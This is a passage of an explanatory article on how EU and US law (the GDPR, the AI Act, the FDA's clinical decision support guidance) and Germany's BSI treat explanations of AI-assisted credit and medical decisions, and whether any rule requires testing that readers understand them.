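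This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but it can still apply when a bank officer makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA Holding*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant's claim to an explanation under the GDPR therefore becomes stronger as the bank's officers rely more on the score.

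The law may change again. The package that led to the new AI dates also proposed GDPR amendments, which were still being negotiated when the AI changes took effect, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Why software for patients is different

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives examples of software that fails them:

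| Condition for the exemption | Example that fails it |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from sensors | A program that highlights abnormalities in a scan |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines | A program that bases a diagnosis on sources nobody can verify |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | An app that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient |
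| It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them | An alarm for sepsis, which leaves too little time for a review |

The first condition rules out any program that reads X-rays, however good its saliency maps are. The third rules out software that advises patients or their carers, even if its explanations are clear and faithful, because Congress limited the exemption to recommendations for health professionals.

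The distinction makes sense if the professional's own judgement protects the patient. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes a user with enough time and training to assess the evidence behind a recommendation, which most patients can't do. Classing an app as a device does not ban it, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some software it considers low-risk. But relying on professionals' judgement is optimistic, since explanations have often failed to stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice.

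To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software needs, how they built the algorithm and how it performed in clinical studies. The doctor should also see relevant facts about her patient, including which data are missing. These are recommendations, so a company can choose another approach that still enables an independent review.

In one example, a program reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, and the doctor has plenty of time. The program is still a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the training data resemble her patients or which variables influenced the recommendation.

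A feature attribution could supply only the last of these. The FDA therefore expects more than an explanation of one output, and a company could not avoid regulation just by adding a SHAP chart. But the legal condition concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible, so a program could meet it and still leave many doctors unable to spot a mistake.

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. A program that recommends a single antibiotic could qualify. The new guidance also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the doctor.

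Software built on a language model can also qualify. In the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that such software may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its advice. A fluent rationale may not be enough, because it can leave out what influenced the answer. A doctor could check the advice more easily if the software also showed her the relevant guideline or study.

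### The German office's doubts

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, wrote its 2025 white paper partly for experts on committees that work out how to apply the AI Act. The BSI doubts that after-the-fact explanations are secure and reliable enough for official assessments or consumer protection, although people often present explanation methods as the way to assess whether AI products meet the law. It accepts that the methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models.

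The difference between these uses is reasonable. A developer can test a suspicious saliency map, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the markers on X-rays. If the map was wrong, she has only lost some time. An assessor may approve a product because its explanations look harmless, and those explanations come from the company that wants the approval. A consumer has even less chance to test the explanations she receives.

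Fresz and colleagues similarly find that each area of law requires explanations with different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide these properties, especially faithfulness and reliable confidence estimates.

These doubts apply more to some explanations than to others. If a lender tells an applicant that 3 missed payments would have been enough, an authority with access to the model can check the claim by entering that number. A saliency map can't be checked so simply.

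Much of what the law requires can be done without calculating attributions. For example, a bank can give an applicant her data, and a provider can report how often its system is wrong.

### Does anyone have to prove that readers understand?

None of these rules explicitly requires evidence that typical readers draw the right conclusions from an explanation. They mostly leave it to the company to judge whether its explanations are adequate, or to an authority or court after a dispute:

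| Rule | Reader | What the reader should be able to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | Interpret the output and use it properly | For credit scoring, the provider itself before sale |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person who oversees the system | Interpret the output correctly and override it | For credit scoring, the provider itself before sale |
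| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision | Learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | An authority or court, if the person complains |
| GDPR and C-203/22 | The person subject to an automated decision | Understand the decision and contest it | A data protection authority or court, if the person complains |
| Cures Act | The health professional | Review the basis of the advice independently | The company, and the FDA if it has doubts |

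The AI Act comes closest to requiring proof. Article 9 obliges providers to test high-risk systems and ensure they comply with the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. Arguably, a provider can't know whether officers can interpret an output correctly without watching some of them try. But the article does not specify such a test, and among the systems the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body. A provider of credit scoring software could therefore decide that a clear manual is enough.

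Complaints are a slow substitute for testing. The Austrian woman won her case against the credit assessment firm in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the judgment when the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. People also complain only if they notice that something is wrong, and someone who has misread an explanation may think she understood it.

According to the FDA's guidance, developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review the basis of the advice. When asked at the March 2026 briefing what evidence would be suitable, the FDA official said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request information about such testing if it doubted that a product qualified for the exemption.

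In Europe, the delayed technical standards could still require providers to test explanations on people like the intended readers. Until a standard or an authority requires such testing, a provider can follow the text of Article 14 closely without knowing how many loan officers misread its explanations.
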